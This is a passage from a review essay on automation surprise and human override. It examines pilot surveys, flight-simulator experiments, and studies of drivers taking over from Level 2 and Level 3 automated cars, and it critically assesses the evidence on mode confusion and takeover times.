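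An override would have created its own dangers even in those cases. A control that forced the reversers open on the runway could do the same in flight. At Bilbao, two pilots pulling together without any protection might have stalled the aircraft just above the ground. Airbus instead changed the conditions that triggered the protection and kept the limit itself. This narrower fix seems better when engineers can identify the misleading condition, although it does nothing for conditions they have not thought of.

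At Colgan and Wootton Bassett, the overrides were already too easy for people who misunderstood the situation. If overriding the stick pusher had taken 40 pounds of force instead of 80, the captain's first pull would have overridden it. People can make the same mistake when an automated system only issues instructions. Before the Überlingen collision in 2002, one crew descended against a resolution advisory.

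Requiring more force for an override is not a reliable solution, because a determined pilot can pull hard and still be wrong. The Colgan captain pulled twice as hard as he needed to override the pusher. A pusher that nobody could overpower would also be deadly if a faulty sensor triggered it, as the MAX crashes suggest. A more specific override would have been safer at Wootton Bassett. If the valve had released only the AWS brake demand, the crew could have avoided their delay and TPWS would still have braked the train.

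The Patriot operators needed working identification equipment, contact with other units and, if possible, more time before firing, rather than a more convenient veto. In the F/A-18 case, a clear warning that "ready" meant "launch" might have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

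## What pilots report in surveys

Surveys reach some of the crews missing from accident records, because researchers can ask working pilots about ordinary flights. But pilots only report a problem if they noticed it, remember it and are willing to describe it. A pilot who never discovers that the autopilot was in the wrong mode cannot report it. If the Air Inter aircraft had cleared the mountain near Strasbourg, its pilots might never have counted that approach as a surprise.

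### About three surprises a year

De Boer and Hurts (2017) give the most direct estimate of how often automation surprises pilots in *Automation surprise*, based on a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. They asked each pilot about their most recent surprise, described as a moment that prompts a question such as "What is it doing now?" This definition includes very mild events. One pilot described how entering a new approach in the flight computer can make the aircraft turn back towards the start of that approach. The pilot knew why this happens and felt surprised for only a fraction of a second.

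The pilots averaged about three surprises a year. According to *Models of Automation Surprise*, which draws on the same questionnaire, the median pilot made 28 flights a month, so three surprises a year is roughly one in every 100 flights. Fewer than 10 percent of the surprises put the aircraft in an undesired state, meaning a position, speed or configuration that reduces the safety margin. One pilot reported damage. De Boer and Hurts estimate that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years. If a tenth of three surprises a year led to an undesired state, a pilot would have one about every three years, which matches the longer interval.

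These rates are low for one pilot, but an airline with 1,000 pilots would have about 3,000 surprises a year. The number of separate events would be lower, because one event can surprise both pilots.

The survey may overstate the share of surprises that lead to an undesired state. Each pilot described only the latest surprise, so a pilot who has ten a year counts no more than a pilot who has one. If the pilots with many surprises have mostly trivial ones, the true share is lower than the survey suggests. Pilots may also have described the latest surprise they could remember, which would favour serious ones.

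Recruitment could have inflated the reported frequency of automation surprise. Fly-Over's *Questionnaire 'human interaction on the flight deck'* (2013), a post on a pilots' forum that appears to be an invitation to this survey, named automation surprise as the subject. Pilots with a memorable experience of it had more reason to respond. Another forum user asked whether hindsight would bias the pilots' recollections.

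De Boer and Hurts found that surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight control modes, and during duty periods of over eight hours. They conclude that surprise comes from the complexity of the system and its interface rather than from cognitive errors. These results don't fully support that conclusion, because only one of the three factors concerns the machine, and tired or inexperienced pilots may well make more mistakes with the same equipment.

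The evidence on automation is also mixed. In a 2014 study, Hurts and de Boer found no significant correlation between an aircraft's degree of automation and how often its pilots were surprised. In *Automation surprise looked at from a Demands-Resources Perspective* (2016), they tested the combination of automation and time on duty, expecting more surprises when one was high and the other low. The averages from 200 pilots matched this prediction, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

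### The same answers as a test of theory

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, de Boer and Sidney Dekker used answers from the Dutch survey to compare the complacency and sensemaking models. They looked at whether pilots lost trust in the automation, who discovered the surprise and what the pilots thought had caused it. They judged that all three results favoured the sensemaking model.

Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 106 (59 percent) said their trust had not changed. Another 57 reported a small loss, and 17 chose 4 or more on a scale from 1 (no change) to 6 (much less trust). The question began by stating that surprises can make automation seem less trustworthy, so its wording did not steer pilots towards "no change". But a pilot who has three surprises a year will usually have had dozens before the latest one. If only the early surprises reduce trust, a question about the latest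 one will not detect the loss.

Asked who had discovered the surprise, 89 percent of pilots said they had noticed it themselves. Another 7 percent credited an alert and 5 percent the other pilot. Pilots may find it easier to remember surprises they caught themselves, a possibility that de Boer and Dekker mention but consider slightly far-fetched. Suppose pilots really catch 75 percent of their surprises and are three times as likely to remember those. The share of remembered surprises that they caught themselves would be:

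(75 × 3) / (75 × 3 + 25) = 90 percent

A moderate bias in memory could therefore produce the Dutch figure. But if pilots caught only half of their surprises, they would have to be about eight times as likely to remember the ones they caught as the others to produce it. Pilots probably discover most of the surprises that anyone discovers, though that does not rule out complacency.

De Boer and Dekker also report that the answers on trust and discovery were very unlikely to be due to chance. Their test compares the answers with an even spread across the options, which neither theory predicts, so the result is not evidence for one theory over the other.

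The third comparison concerns causes. Pilots could tick several for each surprise, and they ticked 315 for the 180 surprises. The published percentages have different bases, since the 63 percent for malfunction is a share of surprises and the 12 percent for complacency is a share of all causes ticked. The table converts them all to shares of surprises, assuming that the published figures for manual input and knowledge were already calculated that way.

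| Cause | Share of latest surprises | Average rating as a cause in general (1 = never, 6 = very often) |
|---|---|---|
| System malfunction | 63% | Not stated |
| Wrong manual input | 24% | 3.4 |
| Too much trust or complacency | 21% | 2.9 |
| Lack of knowledge about aircraft systems | 19% | 3.1 |
| Lack of situational awareness | 14% | 2.6 |

On this base, pilots blamed complacency for their latest surprise slightly more often than lack of knowledge, although the sensemaking model predicts the reverse. When they rated surprises in general, they rated lack of knowledge slightly higher. Pilots may also under-report complacency, because they may not realize they weren't checking, or may realize it but prefer to give another cause.

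The comparison therefore depends mostly on what pilots meant by "malfunction". The word could mean that the equipment was broken, that the design did not work as its designers intended, or that it worked as intended but the pilot had expected something else. De Boer and Dekker think the last was the most common, because certified aircraft systems are so reliable. They count the malfunction answers as further evidence of poor understanding.

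The automation's reliability is only limited evidence that pilots who ticked "malfunction" were mistaken. If they were all right, each pilot would meet about two malfunctions a year, or one in nearly 180 flights. That rate is not obviously impossible, because certification keeps dangerous failures very rare but allows minor ones to be much more frequent. Treating "malfunction" answers as mistakes also makes the theory hard to refute, because both "malfunction" and "lack of knowledge" then count as support for it. Maintenance records could show which pilots were right, but researchers cannot match them to anonymous answers.

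### Asking pilots to explain

Mauro and colleagues tested what pilots knew instead of asking them to rate their own knowledge. They gave each of 202 airline pilots three of five written accounts of surprises in which the automation had worked properly, and asked for as many explanations as the pilots could think of. There were 178 usable questionnaires. An explanation counted as acceptable if it gave an accurate cause, even if it did not describe how that cause produced the behaviour.

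| What happened | Why | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot turned too late and flew through the radio beam leading to the runway | The aircraft met the beam too sharply, too fast or too close in for the autopilot's normal bank angle | 74 of 89 (83%) |
| The aircraft climbed on after a late change of altitude | The autopilot had already begun to capture the old altitude | 44 of 89 (49%) |
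| After take-off, the aircraft flew straight ahead although the pilot had selected a turn | The autopilot holds the take-off track until it reaches a certain height | 86 of 178 (48%) |
| The aircraft did not join the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the programmed route | 26 of 89 (29%) |
| The aircraft missed altitude limits on a programmed descent | The flight computer could not meet them from the aircraft's position, height and speed | 19 of 89 (21%) |

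The percentages range from 21 to 83. The study's abstract gives the range as 19 to 86 percent, but those figures are numbers of pilots.

Pilots did best on the missed radio beam, a difficulty they would also face when flying by hand. They did worst on the runway change and the programmed descent, where the cause was stored data and calculations that the cockpit does not display. In most aircraft, the crew also cannot see or change the height at which the autopilot will accept a turn after take-off.

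These results give some support to de Boer and Dekker's reading of "malfunction". Fewer than 5 percent of Mauro and colleagues' pilots said they knew only a small or very small amount about automation, yet most of them could not properly explain the two hardest events. A pilot who feels knowledgeable but misunderstands the automation could honestly call a missed runway change a malfunction. The study cannot show how many of the Dutch pilots did this, because Mauro and colleagues chose only events in which nothing was broken.

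Captains averaged about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and first officers about 2,100, but the captains' explanations were no better. The Dutch survey, by contrast, linked experience to fewer surprises. Both findings could be true if pilots gradually learn what the automation usually does without learning why. That knowledge would help them on familiar routes, but much less when an unusual combination of events made the automation do something new.

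### Mode confusion in Brazil

*Automation Surprise*, an article on the aviation website Avi-Go, reports two mode confusions per pilot per year and credits the figure to a survey of 145 pilots by Joris Field. The figures match those in *Analysis of Automation Mode Confusion with Brazilian Airline Pilots* by Albano, Fregnani and de Andrade (2022), who collected 145 responses in June 2021 using questions similar to the Dutch ones. They recruited pilots through an association of crew members at the airline Gol and through messaging groups, and 81 percent of the respondents flew the Boeing 737.

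A third of the pilots reported no mode confusion in their last year of flying, and about half reported one to three cases. The average was 2.01 cases, with a margin of error of 0.40. Pilots answered in ranges, and using the midpoint of each range reproduces this average. It would be about 1.5 if everyone who chose "one to three" had been confused once, and about 2.5 if they had all been confused three times. The pandemic had cut airline schedules in the year before the survey, so the rate per flight may have been higher than the yearly figure suggests.

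The Brazilian average is reasonably consistent with the Dutch one, since mode confusion is only one source of surprise. Two or three noticed events a year seems a fair working estimate for an airline pilot, but both surveys relied on volunteers' memories, and neither can show how often pilots are confused without ever noticing.

Vertical navigation, in which the flight computer manages both height and speed along a programmed path, caused the most trouble. Of the Brazilian pilots, 89 percent said the most confusing modes were those for the vertical path combined with speed. Albano and colleagues give an example from a descent. An unexpected tailwind pushes the aircraft above its planned path, and the autopilot lets it gain some speed and drift up to 150 feet above the path. If the autopilot still cannot hold the path, it automatically switches to a mode that controls speed but no longer follows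 the path. The crew may then miss an altitude limit or have to abandon the approach. The questionnaire listed mostly 737 modes, which probably skewed the answers toward that aircraft's vertical modes, but the pilots studied by Mauro and colleagues also did worst on a programmed descent.

Most of the confusions ended with a small correction. Forty pilots mentioned correcting the vertical path, 12 mentioned an unstable approach followed by a go-around, and only four mentioned returning to manual flight. Pilots may also have disconnected the autopilot to make some of the corrections, but few described their response as taking over.

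As in the Netherlands, most pilots (81 percent) said they had noticed the problem themselves, but 17 percent credited the other pilot, more than three times the Dutch share. The causes also ranked differently. High workload and poor mode awareness led with 41 mentions each, followed by fatigue with 31, lack of knowledge with 30 and malfunction with 27. Albano and colleagues had asked about mode confusion, which is by definition a mistaken belief, so their respondents had less reason to mention broken equipment. The difference suggests that the Dutch ranking depended partly on the wording of the question.

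### Surveys from 2025

Ko, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*, asked 92 pilots, recruited through LinkedIn, about every kind of startling or surprising event. Automation surprise was the one they reported most often, ahead of engine failures and lightning strikes. (Another survey, *Recovery from startle and surprise*, asked 239 airline pilots about a recovery routine.)

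Pilots rated the mental workload of an automation surprise among the highest of any event, while disorientation and bird strikes caused the most stress. This fits the idea that automation tends to puzzle pilots without startling them. However, the ratings come from few events, including ten automation surprises and three bird strikes. The respondents were also unusually senior, and more than half were instructors or examiners. Ko and colleagues asked about events from any point in a pilot's career, so their counts can't be used to update the Dutch estimate of surprises per year.

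## Experiments with pilots in flight simulators

In a simulator, researchers can count the surprises that pilots never notice and so cannot report in surveys. The researchers choose the fault and when it begins, so they can also record a pilot's failure to react. Johnson and Pritchett, for example, triggered the wrong mode themselves when they restaged the Strasbourg descent. Researchers can also present the same fault under two conditions and compare the results, which accident investigators cannot do.

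### Looking at a mode without acting on it

A pilot who misses a mode change may not have looked at the mode label, or may have looked without understanding it. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked pilots' eyes to distinguish the two cases, and published the results in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a talk given before the team had analysed its data, describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400, each made a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that did not move. An experimenter acted as the second pilot.

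Some of the planned events were everyday complications. A runway change deleted the take-off speeds and left a gap in the programmed route, and a controller later took the aircraft off that route, so the pilot had to re-engage the navigation modes. The researchers also introduced artificial events, displaying a false mode label three times and, near the end, removing the indication that guides the aircraft down to the runway. After landing, each pilot took a test on how the modes work.

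Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens found that pilots watched basic values such as speed and altitude much more than the mode labels, and often did not check that a mode they had selected was active. In the most revealing event, the researchers put the autopilot in VNAV ALT, a mode that holds the present altitude, during the cruise. The aircraft would then not start down at the programmed point unless the pilot restored VNAV PTH, the mode that follows the programmed path. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that 4 of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label and did nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

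A more conspicuous label might have helped the seven pilots who apparently never looked, but probably not the nine who did. Neither weak nor strong automation bias describes those nine well, because they looked at the evidence but did not recognise that it indicated a problem. A mistaken belief about the modes could explain this. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes Boeing researchers who counted about 25 autopilot and engine-power modes on a typical airliner. The researchers found that some pilots wrongly assume every vertical navigation mode takes its target altitude from the programmed flight plan. A pilot who believed that could read "VNAV ALT" and still expect the descent to begin on schedule.

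The nine pilots may not all have had the same problem, because an eye tracker records where a pilot is looking, not what the pilot is thinking. Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot can stare at a display while daydreaming or listening to the radio, and can notice a change in peripheral vision without looking straight at it. They recommend combining eye tracking with other evidence, such as what pilots do, what they say and what they know about the system.

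The false labels are weaker evidence than the VNAV ALT event. Very few of the pilots who looked at the false or unsuitable mode information corrected it. But if a label changes and the aircraft keeps flying as it should, a pilot might reasonably trust the aircraft's behaviour over the label. The VNAV ALT event had a real consequence, so the pilots had a clear reason to act.

Later studies suggest that no single way of scanning a cockpit is correct. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) found that some pilots spent at least twice as long as others on the same display. In one study of pilots flying an approach by hand, the best four of 20 spent more time than the rest on the attitude indicator, which shows pitch and bank. In another, ten pilots flew an approach on autopilot that they should have abandoned, and the five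 who wrongly continued had spent more time on that indicator than the others. Mumaw and colleagues argue that skilled monitoring consists of comparing each value with an expected one, so a pilot without a correct expectation can look in the right place at the right time and learn nothing.

### The same emergency, expected and unexpected

Airlines usually train pilots for emergencies the pilots know are coming. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a test of this training by Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They presented 18 pilots with familiar emergencies, both when the pilots expected them and when they did not. According to *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017), the pilots took longer to respond to unexpected events and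 had substantial difficulty applying procedures they had learned. But Casner's team did not report checking whether the unexpected events had surprised the pilots.

Landman and colleagues had twenty airline pilots practise recovering from stalls and other upsets in a moving simulator. Each pilot then met the same stall twice. A sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, while the simulator trimmed the nose up without alerting the pilot. One time, the pilots knew that the stall would come as they passed a landmark. The other time, they believed that the stall exercises were over and that they were about to experience illusions of motion. As the stall began, the experimenter asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, which drew their eyes away from the instruments. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

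The researchers used the simulator's recordings to check four parts of the standard recovery:

| Part of the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle before using the other controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.69 |
| Lower the nose before making large roll or rudder corrections | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.23 |
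| React promptly to the stall warning and avoid setting it off again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.61 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.85 |

Cohen's d measures the size of an effect on a common scale, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. On average, pilots completed 2.3 of the four parts when they expected the stall and 1.0 when they did not, and no pilot did better when surprised.

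The deception raised the pilots' average rating of surprise from 1.4 to 8.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. Startle rose less, from 1.2 to 4.3, and anxiety did not change significantly. Surprise can therefore disrupt a recently practised procedure without making pilots much more anxious, as Landman's theory of mismatched frames predicts. One pilot described having had a different "mental image" of the coming task and needing to switch. The ratings of confusion support the theory less, since they rose only from 2.8 to 3.5, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

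The motion-sickness question makes the results harder to interpret. Surprised pilots first moved the controls 4.1 seconds after the tailwind began, compared with 2.0 seconds when they expected the stall, and part of that delay must come from looking away. The stall was asymmetric, so one wing dropped if the pilot did not act. A pilot who started two seconds later may have faced a larger roll and so been more tempted to level the wings before lowering the nose. The experiment measures the combined effect of surprise and distraction, which often occur together in real flight, but not how much each contributed.

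The scores also understate how well the pilots recovered. Every pilot recovered without a dangerous loss of height or excessive speed, and surprise added only about 190 feet to an average height loss of 1,500 feet. Pilots who failed to lower the nose first did not necessarily pull back as the Colgan captain had done. One pilot failed that check by pushing fully forwards and correcting the roll at the same time.

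Many pilots missed parts of the recovery even when they knew the stall was coming, so the short practice had not made them proficient. Landman and colleagues could not rule out that fully trained pilots would perform as well when surprised as when they expected the stall. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that the study showed only that ignoring the challenges of surprise is dangerous, and did not establish how to train pilots for them.

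### Startle and a listening task

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, tried to separate the effects of startle and surprise. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight short scenarios alone in a moving simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft. Two scenarios were normal flights. In the other six, an engine failed, a wing flap stuck, heavy cargo slid towards the tail, lightning struck, the main display went black, or a bird hit a sensor and set off a false stall warning.

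As they flew, the pilots heard a digit every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd and twice if it was even. The researchers compared each pilot's reaction times in the 28 seconds after the event with their times on the runway. Slower responses suggest that the event left the pilot less spare attention. After each flight, the pilots filled in questionnaires that scored their startle and surprise from 1 to 5.

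Pilots answered about 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point of startle (95 percent confidence interval roughly 15 to 83 milliseconds). Chen and colleagues found no significant link between surprise and reaction time, and neither startle nor surprise was significantly related to the number of correct answers. Startle had a smaller effect than the engine failure. The difference between the lowest and highest startle scores corresponds to about 196 milliseconds, while the engine failure added 257 milliseconds compared with a normal take-off, even after the analysis accounted for startle and surprise.

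This does not show that surprise is harmless, partly because the analysis allowed for the average difference between scenarios. It therefore tested whether a pilot who was more surprised than others by the same event also answered more slowly. If every pilot had scored 5 for surprise when the cargo moved and 1 on a normal flight, the scores would have added no information beyond which scenario the pilot had flown, and the analysis could not have detected an effect of surprise, however large. The real scores varied more than that. Pilots also tended to answer more slowly in the scenarios that surprised them more (a correlation of 0.72), but this is weak evidence of harm because there were only eight scenarios and the more surprising ones were usually more startling too.

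The listening task also did not measure how well pilots understood the aircraft. A pilot could sort digits quickly while being wrong about what the aircraft was doing, or slowly because they were rightly putting flying first. The task lasted less than half a minute after each event, but confusion about automation can last much longer. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may not have required enough explanation to overload anyone. A pilot whose screen goes black, for example, can see at once what has failed and turn to the backup display. None of the scenarios included an unexplained change of autopilot mode or the mixture of false warnings and repeated trim movements that occurred on the MAX.

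The questionnaires are also a weakness because pilots completed them after the flight, when those who had struggled might remember being more startled. Diarra and colleagues recommend adding physiological measures, but in the stall experiment, heart rate rose by about 14 beats per minute whether or not the pilots expected the stall, so it did not distinguish surprise from the effort of recovering.

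The results of the two experiments are compatible. Landman and colleagues created a large difference in surprise and measured whether pilots followed a procedure, while Chen and colleagues used smaller differences in pilots' own ratings of surprise and measured spare attention. Landman and colleagues' stall experiment is stronger evidence about cause because they controlled when each pilot was surprised.

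### Pilots who expect trouble

Participants in a simulator study know that something may go wrong, so they may be more alert than on an ordinary flight unless the researchers deceive them. Some of Landman's pilots said they dropped out of "performance mode" because they wrongly believed that a new phase of the experiment had begun.

Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2010), in *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events*, a report for NASA, estimated how much expectation matters by pooling earlier experiments. All the events had a clear beginning and a response that researchers could measure. Pilots still missed 32 percent of them across 26 studies. They missed the first event more often than later ones, but only when it was outside the window:

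| Where the event appeared | Missed when it was the first event | Missed when it was a later event |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the window | 80 of 161 (50%) | 92 of 406 (23%) |
| Inside the cockpit | 14 of 34 (41%) | 89 of 219 (41%) |

Gore and colleagues suggest that pilots already expect problems inside the cockpit, so a first event there surprises them less. With only 34 first events, that comparison is uncertain. The pooled figures exclude events with conflicting signs or a lengthy diagnosis. Both are common in automation surprises, so the figures may understate how often pilots miss these surprises.

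Simulators can also make pilots look more compliant than they are. Some experiments tested whether pilots would notice mistakes in a controller's instructions, which is similar to deciding whether to obey an automated order. When instructions arrived as text messages, pilots missed 54 percent of the impossible ones, such as an order to climb to an altitude below the aircraft. They missed 85 percent of the possible but inappropriate ones, such as an order to turn onto an occupied taxiway. Gore and colleagues warn that the second figure may be too high, because participants tend to go along with a simulation and may not question an instruction they would challenge at a real airport.

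Pilots' lives are not at risk in a simulator, and this changes their behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Gore and colleagues cite a 1994 comparison of simulator experiments with real flights. When the symbols on a head-up display did not line up with the world outside, pilots in simulators tended to ignore the display and fly by the outside view, while pilots in flight did the opposite. Pilots in simulators also failed to see approaching aircraft that pilots in flight appeared to detect earlier. Simulator experiments may therefore exaggerate an effect or show the reverse of what happens in flight.

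The experiments are also small, partly because a researcher can take each pilot completely by surprise only once. If 4 of 20 pilots correct a mode, the true proportion among similar pilots could plausibly be from about 8 to 42 percent. Even when all 20 recover from a stall, as Landman's pilots did, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 14 percent. Researchers can still detect differences as large as those in the stall experiment with so few pilots, but an airline would need far more evidence before relying on its crews to recover every time.

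## Studies of drivers taking over from automated cars

Airlines can train their pilots for emergencies and test them regularly, but carmakers sell automation to drivers who may never have practised taking over from it. These drivers may have only a few seconds to take over before the car reaches something it cannot handle.

The driver's duties depend on the system's level of automation, as defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road, even if the system is "hands-free", and step in whenever it makes a mistake. A Level 3 system drives by itself in limited conditions, such as on a motorway in good weather. It is "eyes-off", meaning the driver may look away until it issues a takeover request.

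Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck argue in *DEV* (2025) that the levels do little to help drivers understand their responsibilities. Journalists can also mix them up. TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026) is actually about an eyes-off system, and Ford already sells a hands-free one.

A Level 2 system can fail silently. If its sensors miss an obstacle, the car drives on as before, and the driver's only warning is seeing the obstacle. A Level 3 system should recognise that it is reaching its limits and request that the driver take over. The time between this takeover request and the collision or other limit is called the time budget. If the driver does nothing, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop. A Level 3 system could also miss an obstacle and issue no request, and a driver who was reading would then have little chance of noticing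 the obstacle.

### How long drivers take to respond

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They defined takeover time as the time from the request to take over, or from the hazard if there was no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The experiments yielded 520 average times, each for a group of drivers in one set of conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds.

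The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures variation among the group averages, not among individual drivers, so a designer cannot use it to work out how many drivers would need more than, say, five seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

Some experiments compared two conditions directly, which gives the best evidence about causes:

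| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 seconds slower |
| A visual task with the hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| A second takeover instead of a first | 1.00 second faster |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal* | 1.41 seconds faster |

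*Five or fewer studies.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time to do so. They took an average of 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. Takeover time therefore depends partly on how quickly drivers think they need to act, which may be why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. Older drivers may react more slowly but choose to take over sooner.

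The effects can add up. In a statistical model of all 520 averages, a driver doing a visual task with free hands responds to an urgent audible request in 2.15 seconds. Holding a device multiplies this by 1.26, and having to allow for other road users multiplies it by 1.20:

2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25 seconds

Real drivers may be slower than these averages suggest. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people drove in more than one condition, so many of them had already practised taking over. A car owner may meet a first takeover request after months of driving. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded, and only five of the experiments used a real car.

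*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) summarises another review of how well people drove after taking over. The time budget, other activities and previous practice mattered there too, as did tiredness, alcohol and trust in the automation.

### From the first touch to safe driving

At 120 km/h a car covers 33.3 metres per second, or 91 metres in the average takeover time. Suppose a Level 3 car at that speed issues a request seven seconds before it would reach a stationary vehicle, a typical budget in simulator studies. The obstacle is then 233 metres away. If the driver brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs:

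braking distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration) = 33.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 79 metres

That leaves 154 metres, so the driver has to start braking within 4.6 seconds. An average driver would have almost two seconds to spare. But crashes depend on the slowest drivers, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot show what time budget is safe. They also found that takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer (a correlation of 0.82), so a phone in the hand probably delays the slowest drivers by more than the average 1.33 seconds.

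In some experiments with short time budgets or high mental workload, drivers took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against treating a low average takeover time as a design target, and would rather give drivers more time by improving the car's sensors.

In a study on public roads near Gothenburg, Pipkorn measured how long drivers took to switch off automation and to return to watching the road as usual. Thirty Volvo employees sat at the wheel of a car that appeared to drive itself, while a hidden driver controlled it from the back seat. Each participant received four takeover requests during an hour's drive. Everyone switched the automation off within 10 seconds, but they did not watch the road as much as in ordinary driving until 15 seconds after the request.

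A driver who switched off the automation after five seconds could therefore be responsible for the car for another ten seconds while still looking away more than usual. At 120 km/h, the car travels 333 metres in that time. Several participants switched off the automation without having looked ahead at all. After 72 percent of the requests, drivers looked first at the instrument panel, where the message appeared, so a different display might shorten the delay.

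### Watching an obstacle and hitting it

Drivers of Level 2 cars should already be watching the road. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether watching is enough to avoid a crash. On a Swedish test track, 106 Volvo employees supervised a car that followed another vehicle at about 70 km/h and steered almost perfectly. After 30 minutes, the lead vehicle swerved around an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. The test car braked by itself for the first 30 participants but not for the other 76, of whom 21 (28 percent) hit the object.

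All 76 drivers were told they were responsible for supervising the car and intervening. Sixty also received training that described obstacles the car would not detect. Everyone got reminders if they looked away too much, and 30 also got reminders to hold the wheel.

| Preparation and reminders | Object | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions, attention reminders | Bag | 5 of 16 |
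| Training, attention reminders | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Training, attention reminders | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training, attention and hands-on-wheel reminders | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |
| Training, attention and hands-on-wheel reminders | Bag | 4 of 15 |

The groups are too small to rule out a modest benefit from training or from holding the wheel, but neither eliminated the crashes. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. Several of those who crashed said they had expected the car to brake or steer. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza, 2021) re-examined the 76 drivers and found that only those with high trust had crashed. All but one of the drivers looked surprised during the event, so most of those who crashed had probably seen the object.

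Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers crashed because they wrongly predicted what the car would do. This error resembles the strong form of automation bias. A conventional monitoring camera would not detect it, because a driver can make it with eyes on the road and hands on the wheel.

The detailed figures weaken the claim slightly. Of the 16 drivers who crashed in the last experiment, about six glanced away in the final five seconds, compared with about three of the 44 who did not crash. Inattention may have contributed to some crashes. The drivers also rated their trust after the event, when some may have been trying to explain why they had not acted.

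The figures for how much warning the drivers had are also inconsistent. The lead vehicle reportedly moved aside "about 20 m" from the object, or about three seconds before the test car would reach it. But at 70 km/h a car covers 58 metres in three seconds, and 20 metres in about one. Pipkorn's later account also gives three seconds, and the longer time is more plausible because most drivers avoided the object.

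The study shows that a driver can understand the instructions, watch the road and still leave a hazard to the automation. However, the 28 percent is not an estimate of how often owners would hit a real stationary car, because the setting may have encouraged people to wait. Experimenters rode in the car, the other lane was empty, and some participants said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous.

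*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, also found that drivers began to avoid hazards later with Level 2 automation than when driving manually, and came closer to hitting them. Automation affected how soon drivers first looked at the hazard in only one type of event, and that result may have been due to chance.

### The same obstacle after a takeover request

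Pipkorn repeated the test-track event with simulated Level 3 automation. The car issued a takeover request either 18 or 9 seconds before it would reach the object. Even with the shorter warning, drivers had about six seconds to get ready before the lead vehicle moved aside. Although the drivers had been free to do other things for 30 minutes, none hit the object.

The request is probably part of the reason, because it made clear that the car would no longer handle the situation. But drivers in a comparison group also avoided every collision without a request. They used adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and distance but not steering. Having to steer may have kept them from expecting the car to deal with the obstacle. These were separate experiments, so other differences between the groups could also have contributed.

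Pipkorn's results are more encouraging than those from many simulator studies, in which drivers reacted late or swerved harshly after a period of automation. In a typical simulator experiment, the request to take over arrives at the same moment as the obstacle, so the driver has to put down a phone and find the wheel while deciding how to avoid a crash. Pipkorn's drivers had finished those preparations before they saw the obstacle, and they could feel a real car move. Because both the timing and the setting differed, the experiments cannot show how much each contributed to the better results.

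The simulator finding that drivers take over more slowly when they are given more time did not hold on the track either. Drivers took about the same time to switch the automation off whether the request came 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach the object. They had to switch the system off before they could do anything else, so they responded to the request, whereas in many simulators a driver can wait until the obstacle becomes threatening and then brake.

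Drivers do not always perform better on real roads. Pipkorn cites an experiment in San Francisco traffic in which drivers with no previous experience or training took over safely, but needed considerably longer than the Gothenburg drivers, who had practised. Buyers of a new car may be more like the San Francisco group.

### Mistakes about who is driving

The most dangerous mode error is thinking the steering assistance is on when it is off, because then nobody is steering. The crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 made a similar mistake about their autopilot. A driver who makes the reverse error, thinking the assistance is off, steers against it. This is unpleasant, but the driver is still attending to the road. A driver can also know that the system is on but misunderstand what it does, as the drivers who hit the garbage bag did.

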